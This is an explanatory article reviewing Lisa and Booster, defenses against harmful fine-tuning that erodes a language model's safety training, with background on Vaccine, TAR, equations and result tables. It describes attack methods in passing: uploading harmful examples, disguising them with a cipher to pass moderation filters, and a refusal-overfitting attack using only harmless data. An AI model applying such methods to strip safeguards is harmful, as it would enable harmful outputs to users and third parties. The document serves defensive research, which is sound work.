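# Lisa and Booster: two defenses against harmful fine-tuning of language models

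## What is harmful fine-tuning, and how did Vaccine try to stop it?

Lisa and Booster are training methods meant to keep a language model refusing harmful requests after a customer has fine-tuned it on data containing harmful examples. Tiansheng Huang, Ling Liu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed both methods. They presented Lisa at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 and Booster at ICLR in 2025.

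### Fine-tuning as a service

Companies such as OpenAI sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads example prompts with the answers it wants, and the company trains one of its models further on them and runs the customised model on its own servers. Such a model is trained in two stages. In the alignment stage, which happens once for all customers, the provider trains a pretrained model on alignment data, which pairs harmful requests with safe answers. In the fine-tuning stage, which is repeated for each customer, it trains the aligned model on that customer's data. In the simplest case, both stages use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary training on example answers.

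Harmful fine-tuning occurs when the second stage, fine-tuning on a customer's data, undoes the safety training of the first. The data includes harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and the resulting model answers requests it used to refuse. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues gave one of the first demonstrations in October 2023, on OpenAI's own service. According to a 2024 survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, harmful examples broke the model's safety training, and data with nothing openly harmful in it could also break it.

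*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a threat model that Booster shares. A customer uploads n examples, of which a fraction p (the harmful ratio) are harmful. The customer controls only the data. The provider chooses the training algorithm and all its settings, but cannot separate the harmful examples from the rest. The customer need not be malicious, and the survey treats careless data collection as the more common case. In the malicious case it describes, a customer poisons a model to make the provider liable for what its servers send out.

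Real providers do screen uploads, but the assumption that nobody can separate harmful data from harmless data is defensible because screening is imperfect. The Georgia Tech group tested one moderation model, which passed 7.71% of harmful examples and rejected 3.64% of harmless ones. At those rates, if a customer uploaded 1,000 examples with p = 0.1, about 8 of the 100 harmful examples would get through, and the customer would lose about 33 of the harmless ones. Attackers can also disguise their data, for instance by teaching the model a cipher and then uploading harmful examples written in it. Still, after filtering, an upload from a careless customer would probably be closer to p = 0.01 than to the p = 0.1 that the Lisa and Booster experiments use by default. The higher figure fits a provider that does not screen, or an attacker who knows how to get past the filter.

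### Two metrics and a cheap way to train

The group judges every defense by two numbers, harmful score and fine-tune accuracy. The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to unseen harmful requests that a moderation model flags as unsafe. The requests and the moderation model both come from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers. Fine-tune accuracy is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the customer's task. To stand in for that task, the group usually uses SST-2, in which the model labels the sentiment of short texts. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a harder alternative.

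All the experiments train with LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. A typical weight matrix in Llama2-7B, the model the group uses most, is 4,096 × 4,096, or nearly 17 million numbers. A rank-8 LoRA adapter adds to this matrix the product of two smaller ones, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, and training changes only their roughly 65,000 numbers. The group trains one adapter for alignment, merges it into the model, and then trains a second on the customer's data.

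In the Lisa paper, Huang and colleagues used these tools to measure how little harmful data it takes to make a model less safe. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on SST-2 and found that making 5% of the data harmful raised the harmful score by "over 15%". In their main results, the rise for the safety-trained model was slightly smaller, at 14.5 points, from 34.6 to 49.1. Task accuracy was 95.3% both times, so a provider that monitored only the customer's task would not notice the change. Even with clean data, the moderation model flagged about a third of the safety-trained model's answers, so the group's undefended baseline in these early experiments was not very safe to begin with.

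### Vaccine's idea

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), also presented at NeurIPS 2024, was the group's first attempt at a defense. The group wanted to leave the fine-tuning stage unchanged and assume no knowledge of any customer's data, so that the provider would need to run the defense only once.

When a prompt passes through a language model, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and passes it to the next layer. Huang, Hu and Liu ran the alignment data through the model before and after fine-tuning and measured the distance between the two sets of embeddings. The distance grew with the harmful ratio, an effect they named harmful embedding drift. Changes to the weights cause this drift. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the layer's output shifts by ΔW·x, so every later layer receives an input that safety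 training did not prepare it for.

It is less certain that drift causes the loss of safety. In one run, the drift began to climb at about step 1,000 of fine-tuning, and the loss on the alignment data rose after about step 1,500. That order fits the explanation but shows only a correlation, and Vaccine presents the causal claim as a conjecture. A later survey by the same authors still lists as unknown whether all harmful fine-tuning produces such drift.

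Vaccine trains the model to keep giving safe answers while something pushes its embeddings around. Let w be the model's weights and f the loss on the alignment data. Add a small vector εₗ to the output of each layer l, and write ε for all these vectors together. Vaccine then seeks

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ r of f(w, ε) ]

The inner problem is to find the shift of total length at most r that most damages the safe answers. The outer problem is to find weights whose loss stays low even under that shift.

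Solving the inner problem exactly would be far too slow, so the authors approximate it. For small shifts, the loss changes by roughly the sum over layers of εₗ·gₗ, where gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's embedding. A sum of that kind is largest when ε points in the same direction as the gradient and uses up the whole allowance r. This gives the worst shift in closed form:

εₗ = r · gₗ / ‖g‖

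Here g is the vector formed by joining the gradients of all the layers. The more sensitive the loss is to a layer, the larger that layer's share of the shift. To the same approximation, the worst shift raises the loss by r‖g‖, so Vaccine in effect adds a penalty on how sensitive the safe answers are to shifts in the embeddings.

Each training step needs two passes through the model. In the first, the provider runs a batch of alignment data forward and backward to obtain the gradients gₗ, and computes the shifts from them. In the second, it runs the same batch again with the shifts added to each layer's output, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and updates them. This roughly doubles the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama2-7B. The extra memory measured in the Vaccine paper was only about 0.1 GB. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), a follow-up method, treats memory as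 a bigger problem because the provider must hold activations, gradients and shifts for every layer at once, so it perturbs only selected layers.

The direction of the shift matters. With r = 2, Vaccine reached a harmful score of 49.0 and an accuracy of 93.6%. Replacing the computed shift with random noise weak enough to keep accuracy at 93.8% gave a harmful score of 56.4. Stronger noise brought the score down to 53.6, but accuracy fell to 69.6%. Raising r from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2, but also lowered accuracy by about five points.

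### What Vaccine achieved, and where it failed

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 SST-2 examples. At p = 0.05, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6 to 42.8 and accuracy from 94.8% to 93.0%. That is a real gain in safety, though the moderation model still flagged more than four answers in ten. The gain shrank as the share of harmful data rose. At p = 0.2, the harmful score was 60.0 without Vaccine and 56.6 with it, and with 500 test prompts a gap of that size is not far outside sampling noise. Huang and colleagues replied that a provider would more easily spot an upload with so much harmful data, which is fair if the data is undisguised.

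More data was a bigger problem than a higher ratio. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, tested Vaccine again, with the harmful ratio at 0.1 and the size of the upload growing from 500 to 2,500 examples:

| Examples (n) | Harmful examples among them | Harmful score, undefended SFT | Harmful score, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 33.7 | 28.3 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 63.9 | 53.6 |
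| 2,000 | 200 | 74.0 | 66.7 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 75.3 | 73.8 |

At 500 examples Vaccine removed two thirds of the harm. At 2,500 it made almost no difference. The Lisa paper has the same result at a larger size: with 5,000 examples and p = 0.1, the Vaccine model scored 52.7 and the undefended one 51.6. (Scores from different papers do not compare directly. The Booster experiments used a different version of the alignment data and different training settings, and their undefended model starts out much safer.)

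Vaccine probably fails because the provider picks r once, in the alignment stage, and the model learns to withstand shifts of about that size, but nothing afterwards limits how far fine-tuning moves the embeddings. At the Booster paper's settings, fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps on 500 examples and 5,000 steps on 2,500 examples. The Lisa paper attributes Vaccine's failure to the number of steps. This may be correct, but the retest cannot confirm it because the larger uploads also contain more harmful examples.

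Lisa and Booster address this weakness at different stages. Lisa brings alignment data back into the fine-tuning stage. Booster stays in the alignment stage and adds harmful data to simulate the attack.

### Who has to control the training

In the Georgia Tech survey, which appeared in September 2024 after both methods, Huang and colleagues sort defenses by when they act. Alignment-stage defenses, such as Vaccine and Booster, change the provider's safety training. Fine-tuning-stage defenses, such as Lisa, change the training on the customer's data. Post-fine-tuning defenses repair the model afterwards. For example, the group's own Antidote finds weights that carry harmful behaviour and sets them to zero. The current version of the survey adds a fourth class for defenses that clean the pretraining data.

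An alignment-stage defense requires extra computation once, while fine-tuning-stage and post-fine-tuning defenses require it for every customer. An alignment-stage defense requires control over only the safety training, and its effect is built into the weights. A fine-tuning-stage defense works only if the defender runs the fine-tuning, and a post-fine-tuning defense works only if the defender holds the finished model before anyone uses it. A company that hosts its own models can use all three, but one that publishes its weights can rely only on an alignment-stage defense, because anyone who downloads them can run ordinary SFT without Lisa.

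The survey is pessimistic about whether published weights can be defended at all. It also questions whether this is the provider's problem, since users who download a model, retrain it and run it themselves are responsible for its output. That argument addresses liability but not the harm a retrained model can do to other people, which is why some groups have built alignment-stage defenses for published models.

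The survey's most useful advice on evaluation is to use different harmful examples for simulating the attack, training the defense and testing the result. Otherwise, the defender is preparing for an attack it has already seen. For alignment-stage defenses, the survey recommends starting from a model without safety training, so that unknown steps in a company's process don't account for the results. It ranks reinforcement learning from human feedback as the most realistic training method, followed by full supervised fine-tuning and then LoRA. It describes GPT-4 as an accurate but expensive judge of harmfulness. In their own experiments, the same researchers use the less expensive options, LoRA and a free moderation model. The survey doesn't rank the defenses it reviews, because each paper tested against different attacks and data. Common test beds such as TamperBench came only later.

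By May 2026, researchers were describing the problem more broadly. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) group attacks and defenses by whether they occur before, during or after fine-tuning. Their attacker may upload data, as in the Georgia Tech threat model, but may also tamper with weights before their release or share a poisoned LoRA adapter. They classify Vaccine and Booster as "pre-tuning immunization" and list the weaknesses of that approach: sensitivity to settings, harmful scores that rise with the harmful ratio, tests that mostly draw attack and defense data from the same source, and no trials beyond supervised fine-tuning. In their own experiments across the three phases, defenses built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

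Li and colleagues also describe an attack that uses no harmful data, so its harmful ratio is zero. The attacker first fine-tunes the model on ten harmless questions, all answered with the same refusal, until it overfits to refusing. The attacker then fine-tunes it on the same questions with ordinary answers, which makes it unlearn the refusals and lose its safety training as well. Across ten models, this worked about as well as openly malicious fine-tuning.

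## How does Lisa work, and what did its authors find?

Lisa works inside the fine-tuning stage, which Vaccine leaves unchanged. While the model learns the customer's task, the provider keeps showing it safe answers so that it does not forget its safety training. Huang and colleagues write this goal as finding the weights w that minimise

f(w) + u(w)

where f is the loss on the alignment data and u is the loss on the customer's data.

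### Bi-State Optimization and excess drift

The group's first attempt, Bi-State Optimization (BSO), alternates between two states. The provider trains the model for K₁ steps on alignment data (the alignment state), then for K₂ steps on the customer's upload (the customer state), and repeats this cycle until training ends. The provider can reuse the data from the alignment stage, which was 10,000 examples in these experiments.

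Huang and colleagues report that BSO, with 500 steps in each state, lowered the harmful score from 49.1 to 41.7 at p = 0.05 and from 51.6 to 46.0 at p = 0.1, with no loss of accuracy. At p = 0.4, it lowered the score by only about two points.

Using half of every customer's training steps for alignment data takes a lot of compute, so the group tried smaller shares. At p = 0.1, the harmful score was 51.6 with no alignment steps, 48.4 with 100 alignment steps and 900 customer steps, and 46.0 with 500 of each. With 100 alignment steps, then, BSO lowered the harmful score by only about three points.

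Huang and colleagues trace this to what they call excess drift. They measured how far the weights moved between the end of one state and the end of the next. (Vaccine's "harmful embedding drift" is measured on the embeddings instead.) With 900 alignment steps and 100 customer steps, the weights moved least, the alignment loss stayed lowest, and the gradient of f + u came close to zero. With few alignment steps, the weights moved further and the alignment loss rose. They conjecture that many consecutive steps in one state move the model to a point that suits only that state's data.

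The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the run with the least drift also had nine times as much training on safe answers as on the customer's data. That much safety training would probably have kept its alignment loss low however much it drifted. Lisa allows a better test because it limits the drift directly and leaves the step counts unchanged.

### The proximal term

Lisa stands for "lazy safety alignment". It keeps BSO's alternation and adds a penalty, called a proximal term, for moving away from the point where the last state ended. Let wₜ be the weights at the end of customer state t, and w̃ₜ the weights at the end of alignment state t. Each cycle then solves two problems:

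Alignment state: w̃ₜ₊₁ = the w that minimises f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

Customer state: wₜ₊₁ = the w that minimises u(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

The proximal term adds ρ(w − w̃ₜ₊₁) to the gradient in the customer state and the matching quantity in the alignment state. Like a spring, it pulls the weights back harder the further they move from the last switching point. A larger ρ strengthens the pull, and ρ = 0 gives BSO again.

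A model with a single weight w shows the effect. Let f = w²/2 be the loss on the alignment data and u = (w − 1)²/2 the loss on the customer's data. The alignment loss is lowest at w = 0, the customer's loss at w = 1, and their sum at w = 1/2. Suppose each state runs until it has solved its problem exactly.

Without the proximal term, the weight keeps jumping between 0 and 1. Training ends with a customer state, so the customer receives w = 1, the same result as training without the alignment steps.

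With the proximal term, setting the derivatives to zero gives the two moves. If the last customer state ended at b, the alignment state ends at a = ρb/(1 + ρ). The next customer state then ends at (1 + ρa)/(1 + ρ). Starting from the aligned model at 0 with ρ = 1, the customer states end at 1/2, then 5/8, then 21/32, and so on towards 2/3. The alignment states approach 1/3. For any ρ above zero, the two states settle at

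a = ρ/(1 + 2ρ) and b = (1 + ρ)/(1 + 2ρ)

At ρ = 9 the two endpoints are about 0.47 and 0.53. A larger ρ brings them closer together, near the weight that minimises f + u.

A large ρ also slows the model's approach to its settling point. Each cycle multiplies the remaining distance by (ρ/(1 + ρ))², which is 0.25 at ρ = 1 and 0.98 at ρ = 99. At ρ = 99, the customer states would eventually settle near 0.50, but after 20 cycles they have reached only 0.17. A model trained with a large ρ can therefore look safe only because it has not yet moved far from its starting point.

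### What the convergence theorem proves

Mathematicians already knew this alternation as the backward-backward algorithm. Banert (2013), in *Backward-Backward Splitting in Hadamard Spaces*, proves that for convex (bowl-shaped) functions it minimises

f(x) + u(y) + (ρ/2) × (distance between x and y)²

over pairs of points x and y, whenever a minimum exists. (Banert writes 1/γ for ρ.) The alternation therefore does not minimise f + u itself. It minimises a relaxed version in which the two points may differ, at a price. *The Geometry of Monotone Operator Splitting Methods* (2023) covers a special case that makes this easy to picture. If f and u only require a point to lie in set C and in set D, the algorithm projects back and forth between the sets and looks for a point in C as close as possible to D. If the sets do not overlap, the two points stay apart.

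A language model's loss is not convex, so Huang and colleagues prove a theorem under other assumptions:

- The gradients of f and u change by at most L times the distance the weights move. L is the smoothness constant.
- ρ is larger than L.
- The relaxed loss above satisfies the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) condition, which limits how flat it can be near a resting point. (This has nothing to do with KL divergence.)
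- Each state solves its problem exactly, and some subsequence of the weights converges.

Under these assumptions, ∇f(w̃ₜ) + ∇u(wₜ) goes to zero. Depending on the flatness that the KL condition allows, it may reach zero in finitely many cycles, shrink geometrically, or shrink more slowly.

The main idea of the proof is short. At an exact solution, the gradient of each state's problem is zero. Adding the two equations gives

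∇f(w̃ₜ₊₁) + ∇u(wₜ₊₁) = −ρ(wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

so the gradients cancel once the weights stop moving from cycle to cycle. To show that they do stop, the authors prove that each cycle lowers the relaxed loss by at least (ρ − L)/2 times the squared distances moved. The loss cannot fall forever, so the moves must shrink to zero. If ρ were below L, this bound would no longer guarantee any decrease.

The theorem is a weaker argument for Lisa than it may seem, because the two gradients that cancel are taken at different points. In the example with ρ = 1, the gradient of f at 1/3 is 1/3 and the gradient of u at 2/3 is −1/3. They add up to zero, yet neither point minimises f + u. BSO with exact minimisation also meets the theorem's measure of convergence, since the gradients of f and u are zero at 0 and 1 respectively, although the weight never stops jumping between those points. The measure therefore doesn't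 distinguish Lisa from the behaviour it is meant to prevent. A large ρ does bring the two sets of weights closer together, since the gap between them at a resting point equals the size of the gradient divided by ρ.

The theorem shows only that a large enough ρ is sufficient for convergence, although the authors describe it as necessary. In the one-weight example, where L is 1, the alternation also converges at ρ = 0.1.

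Real training does not meet the assumptions either. A state of 100 steps with five examples per step uses only 500 of the 10,000 alignment examples, so it ends far from an exact solution. The authors do not estimate L for a language model, so nobody knows whether their default of ρ = 1 exceeds it. More importantly, u is the loss on everything the customer uploaded, including the harmful examples. On a harmful request, f is lower when the model refuses and u is lower when it answers. A converged model is a compromise between the two, and the theorem does not show that this compromise is safe.

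The experiments are better evidence about convergence. The researchers measured the gradient of f + u at a single set of weights, which is the stricter test. Under BSO, the gradient fell and then rose again. Under Lisa with a larger ρ, it moved towards zero, and the drift between states also shrank.

### How much harm Lisa prevented

The main 2024 experiments use Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, in the version without Meta's safety training. The group gave it safety training with 10,000 BeaverTails examples, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 SST-2 examples for 20 passes. Each Lisa cycle had 100 steps on alignment data and 900 on customer data, with ρ = 1. VLGuard, a rival defense, mixes alignment data into the customer's data instead of alternating between the two. The group gave VLGuard 1,000 alignment examples to keep the amount of computation similar.

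| Method | Clean data | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 48.28 | 95.32% |
| Vaccine | 26.6 | 48.5 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 46.86 | 94.47% |
| BSO (100/900) | 34.3 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 50.6 | 46.12 | 95.18% |
| VLGuard | 33.8 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 43.28 | 95.34% |
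| Lisa | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 39.58 | 94.75% |

On average, Lisa's harmful score was 8.7 points lower than SFT's and 3.7 points lower than VLGuard's, and its accuracy fell by about half a point. VLGuard did better than BSO, so Lisa's advantage does not come from alternating between the datasets.

The safety-trained model scored 33.9 before any fine-tuning on customer data, and a model with no safety training scored 55.0 after fine-tuning at p = 0.1. The results therefore span about 20 points, and 33.9 is a better benchmark for Lisa than zero. At p = 0.05, SFT raised the score by 15.2 points and Lisa raised it by 2.7, so Lisa prevented about four fifths of the increase. At p = 0.3, it prevented about half.

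The harmful score is also an imperfect measure of safety training. After fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, the model with no safety training scored 24.1, ten points better than the safety-trained one. The untrained model probably had not learned to refuse anything, but fine-tuning on one-word sentiment labels may have made it give short answers that the moderation model did not flag.

Lisa was a better defense than Vaccine when every uploaded example was harmful (p = 1). Lisa scored 44.1, compared with 53.4 for Vaccine and 52.6 for SFT, where lower is better. Lisa's score was still ten points worse than before fine-tuning.

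With larger uploads, Lisa's accuracy came closer to SFT's, but its harmful score rose. With p fixed at 0.1, Lisa's harmful score at 1,000 examples was 34.8, barely above the starting point, but its accuracy was 91.3%, against 95.1% for SFT. At 5,000 examples the accuracy gap had almost closed and the harmful score had risen to 40.2. Most of that rise came after 3,000 examples, and the experiments stop at 5,000, so they don't show how much protection would remain with a larger upload. The pattern fits the one-weight example, in which the spring delays both useful and harmful learning.

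Lisa reduced accuracy more on GSM8K, the harder mathematics task. For Llama2-7B, it lowered the harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8, but accuracy also fell from 22.1% to 17.9%, a loss of nearly a fifth of the correct answers. The accuracy of OPT-2.7B, a smaller and older model, fell from 6.6% to 2.4%. Mistral-7B's accuracy instead rose from 24.3% to 28.0%, while its harmful score fell from 46.9 to 36.7. Each setting was run only once, so it is unclear whether Lisa really helps Mistral with mathematics.

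Huang and colleagues give no error bars. With 1,000 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points on a score near 40. Lisa's lead over SFT is much larger than that, but its lead over VLGuard is less certain.

### Where the protection comes from

The group tested each of Lisa's two ingredients alone. Alternation without the proximal term, which is BSO, had an average harmful score of 46.12, compared with 39.58 for the full method. The proximal term without any alignment data was much safer than the full method, with a score of 32.46, but its average accuracy was 87.02%, compared with 94.75% for Lisa.

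The authors explain that without alignment steps, the proximal term ties the model to its starting point, which is safe but knows little about the customer's task. So most of Lisa's protection seems to come from staying near the aligned model. With alternation, the point the model is tied to can move, so the model can learn the task, and the alignment data limits the harm from that movement. Elastic weight consolidation, which ties the model to a fixed point, did badly in the same experiments, with an average accuracy of 18.2%.

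The proximal term also does the job for which the group designed it, which was to make a small number of alignment steps enough. At p = 0.1 the harmful scores were:

| Alignment steps / customer steps | BSO | Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| 700 / 300 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 | 37.9 |
| 300 / 700 | 46.4 | 39.6 |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4 | 40.9 |

From the top row to the bottom, BSO worsens by 11 points and Lisa by about half as much. This supports the excess-drift explanation better than the original measurements did, because the two methods use the same step counts and differ only in the spring. The evidence is not conclusive, since the spring also holds the model near its safe starting point.

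The default ρ = 1 may not be the best choice. On SST-2, raising it to 10 lowered the harmful score from 40.9 to 36.3 while lowering accuracy by only 0.6 points. At ρ = 0.1 the harmful score was 47.4, little better than BSO. A provider would have to choose ρ without knowing how hard each customer's task is, and the GSM8K results suggest that a high ρ reduces accuracy more on harder tasks.

If much of Lisa's effect comes from limiting how far the model's weights move, ordinary training settings could provide some of the same protection. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps often cause models to become less safe, even when the training data is harmless. The Lisa experiments used the same learning rate for all methods, so they do not show how much of the gap SFT would close with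 better-chosen settings.

### Combining Lisa with other defenses

A provider can use Vaccine and Lisa one after the other. Together they had an average harmful score of 32.86, which is 6.7 points lower than Lisa alone and 14.0 points lower than Vaccine alone, and an accuracy of 93.97%. The paper's text gives the 14.0-point gap as 23%, which its table does not support. Much of the improvement over Lisa comes from the Vaccine model's lower harmful score before fine-tuning, which was 28.5, or 5.4 points below the ordinary aligned model. Harmful data wiped out that advantage under plain SFT, but Lisa preserved it.

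Filtering the customer's data with the BeaverTails moderation model was about as effective as Lisa. Averaged over harmful ratios from 0.1 to 1, SFT scored 45.92, Lisa 39.92, filtering followed by SFT 39.08, and filtering followed by Lisa 34.18. Combining filtering with Lisa brought the score nearly back to its starting level. The combination's advantage over filtering alone was greatest at a harmful ratio of 0.8, where more harmful examples get past the filter.

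These figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. The same moderation model both filtered the data and judged the answers, which probably makes the filter look more effective than it is, because the model may classify answers as harmless if they resemble the examples that passed the filter. The undefended model also scored 46.2 at p = 0.1 here, against 51.6 in the main experiment, and the authors do not explain the difference.

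The group also tried an attack that selects the most damaging examples from a harmless dataset. It raised the SFT model's score only from 33.9 to 34.6, while Lisa's stayed at 33.9. Because the attack had so little effect on the undefended model, it was a weak test of Lisa.

### Costs and limits

Lisa took 125.1 seconds for 1,000 training steps, 8.3% longer than SFT's 115.5 seconds. It also used 3.14 GB more memory than SFT's roughly 48 GB. Huang and colleagues attribute the extra memory to storing the last switching point, but BSO, which has no proximal term, already needed 2.88 GB more than SFT. These increases are modest for one training run, but the authors are mainly concerned that they recur with every customer.

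The authors tested Lisa only on models whose safety training was supervised fine-tuning. They lacked the resources to check whether it works after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method at the time. They acknowledge that their customer tasks were simple and suggest conversational systems and agents as harder tests. Lisa acts during fine-tuning, but they write that a defense applied during alignment would be preferable for efficiency and security, though technically harder to achieve.

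## How does Booster work, and what did its authors find?

Like Vaccine, Booster works in the alignment stage, but it perturbs the model's weights instead of its embeddings and uses harmful data to choose the direction of the perturbation. Huang and colleagues released Booster in about September 2024 and later gave an oral presentation of it at ICLR.

### Harmful perturbation

Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, from w to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss on a few of the customer's examples. Huang and colleagues call a step on harmful examples a harmful perturbation. Such a step lowers h, the loss on harmful data, so the model becomes more likely to produce harmful answers.

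To measure the effect, they fine-tuned one copy of a safety-trained Llama2-7B only on harmful data and another only on SST-2. With harmful data, the harmful score rose substantially and h fell, both on the training examples and on unseen harmful examples. With SST-2, the harmful score hardly changed and h rose slightly.

The authors call harmful perturbation the root reason that these attacks succeed. Training on harmful answers makes them more likely almost by definition. The more useful findings are that the effect spreads to unseen requests and that fine-tuning on SST-2 does little damage. The explanation does not cover some attacks, such as the refusal-overfitting attack that Li and colleagues described in 2026, which uses no harmful data and so involves no harmful perturbation in this sense.

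### The objective

Booster looks for weights that minimise

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

As before, f is the loss on alignment data. Dividing ∇h by its length gives a unit vector, so α is the length of the simulated harmful step. The bracketed term is how much that step lowers the harmful loss, and λ is the weight on that term. The defaults are λ = 5 and α = 0.1.

Each training step needs three gradients:

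1. The provider computes ∇f(w) on a batch of alignment data.
2. It computes ∇h(w) on a batch of harmful data.
3. It moves the weights temporarily to w′ = w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖ and computes ∇h(w′) on the same harmful batch.

It then goes back to w and makes the real update:

w ← w − η[∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w′))]

This approximates the gradient of the objective. The direction of the simulated step depends on w, so the chain rule adds a term containing second derivatives of h. The authors drop that term because computing it for a language model would take a great deal of computation.

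### Why the penalty flattens the harmful loss

Over a short distance, a function falls by roughly its slope times the distance. For small α, the bracket is therefore about α‖∇h(w)‖, and Booster in effect adds a penalty of λα‖∇h(w)‖. This penalty makes harmful answers less sensitive to changes in the weights, whereas Vaccine's makes safe answers less sensitive to shifts in the embeddings.

For example, a model with one weight w might have the harmful loss h = (w − 3)²/2. At w = 0, the loss is 4.5 and its gradient is −3. A harmful step of length α = 0.1 moves the weight to 0.1, where the loss is 2.9²/2 = 4.205. The loss falls by 0.295, close to the estimate α‖∇h‖ = 0.3.

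The dropped term is smaller still. Write g for ∇h(w), ĝ for its direction and H for the matrix of second derivatives of h. The difference that Booster keeps, ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′), is about αHĝ, which is the gradient of α‖∇h‖. The term it drops is

(α/‖g‖) · H(I − ĝĝᵀ)∇h(w′)

The matrix I − ĝĝᵀ removes the component along g. Since ∇h(w′) is g plus a correction of order α, only the correction can contribute to the dropped term. That term is also multiplied by α, so it is of order α². The approximation is therefore good when α is small, unless the gradient is close to zero. With a single weight, the gradient's direction cannot rotate, so the dropped term is exactly zero.

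Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, used the same difference of two gradients for another purpose, flattening the loss on the data a model was meant to learn so that it would do better on new data. They warn that the step must be short enough for the approximation to hold but long enough for the two gradients to differ measurably. A later defense, *Antibody* (2026), is explicitly designed to flatten the harmful loss.

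Booster's penalty also has a side effect in the one-weight example. At w = 0, it contributes −3 − (−2.9) = −0.1 to the gradient, so the update moves the weight towards 3, where the harmful loss is lowest. The harmful loss is also flattest there, so a model can reduce the penalty by learning the harmful data. The alignment loss has to counteract this. If the alignment loss is f = w²/2, the default settings put the minimum of the whole objective at w = 0.5, where h is 3.125, compared with 4.5 at w = 0.

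### The difference from TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had published a related method called TAR about a month earlier. TAR is meant for models that anyone can download. The developer simulates attacks of several fine-tuning steps each and trains the model to stay safe after them, while a second loss preserves its general abilities. Reduced to a single attack step and written in Booster's notation, the objective is

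f̃(w) − λh(w − α∇h(w))

where f̃ is the loss that preserves general abilities. Minimising this makes the harmful loss high after the attack, whereas Booster makes the fall in harmful loss small. If h rose by 10 everywhere, TAR's objective would improve by 10λ and Booster's would stay the same.

This matters because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit. When Huang and colleagues tried to maximise it after a simulated attack, h exploded and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that maximising cross-entropy could make training diverge. Even when training did not diverge, the attacker's loss was high for only the first few steps and then fell quickly. For dangerous knowledge, they instead maximised entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next words. For refusals, they used a loss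 from preference training.

That early recovery is a reason for caution about Booster, which simulates only one step. A customer's fine-tuning run takes thousands.

### The main results

In the default experiment, Huang and colleagues safety-trained Llama2-7B using 5,000 alignment examples and 5,000 harmful ones, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 SST-2 examples with p = 0.1. The two stages used different harmful examples from the same distribution. The comparison includes RepNoise, another alignment-stage defense, which pushes the embeddings of harmful data towards random noise.

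| Method | Clean data | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.2 | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 33.58 | 90.39% |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 | 31.02 | 92.38% |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 28.20 | 92.91% |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 21.88 | 91.13% |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 | 10.94 | 93.03% |

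Booster's average harmful score is a third of SFT's and half of Lisa's. Its protection weakens as the harmful ratio p grows, and at p = 0.2 the moderation model flagged about a quarter of the fine-tuned model's answers.

Most of Booster's accuracy lead over SFT comes from the clean data, where SFT reached only 81.5%. Without the clean-data result, the lead is about half a percentage point. The authors suspect that SFT scored low there because ordinary safety training had taught the model to refuse harmless questions too.

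The other models they tested were Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B, both released in 2024. Booster lowered the harmful score from 64.3 to 11.2 on Gemma and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Qwen. With Lisa, the scores were 30.8 on Gemma and 9.5 on Qwen. Gemma's accuracy fell by 0.8 points with Booster, and Qwen's rose by the same amount.

The paper gives no error bars, but some of its experiments repeat the same settings. With λ = 0 or α = 0, Booster is ordinary SFT, and those runs scored 27.0 and 31.8, while SFT scored 33.7 in the main table. Booster itself scored 8.3 in one place and 4.0 in another. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but Booster's lead over SFT in the default experiment is far larger.

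### Longer fine-tuning

With p fixed at 0.1, Booster's harmful score rose from 3.8 at 500 examples to 8.3 at 1,000, 33.6 at 2,000 and 50.9 at 2,500. At 2,500 examples, Booster still did better than SFT, which scored 75.3, but it no longer had a clear advantage over Lisa, which scored 51.5.

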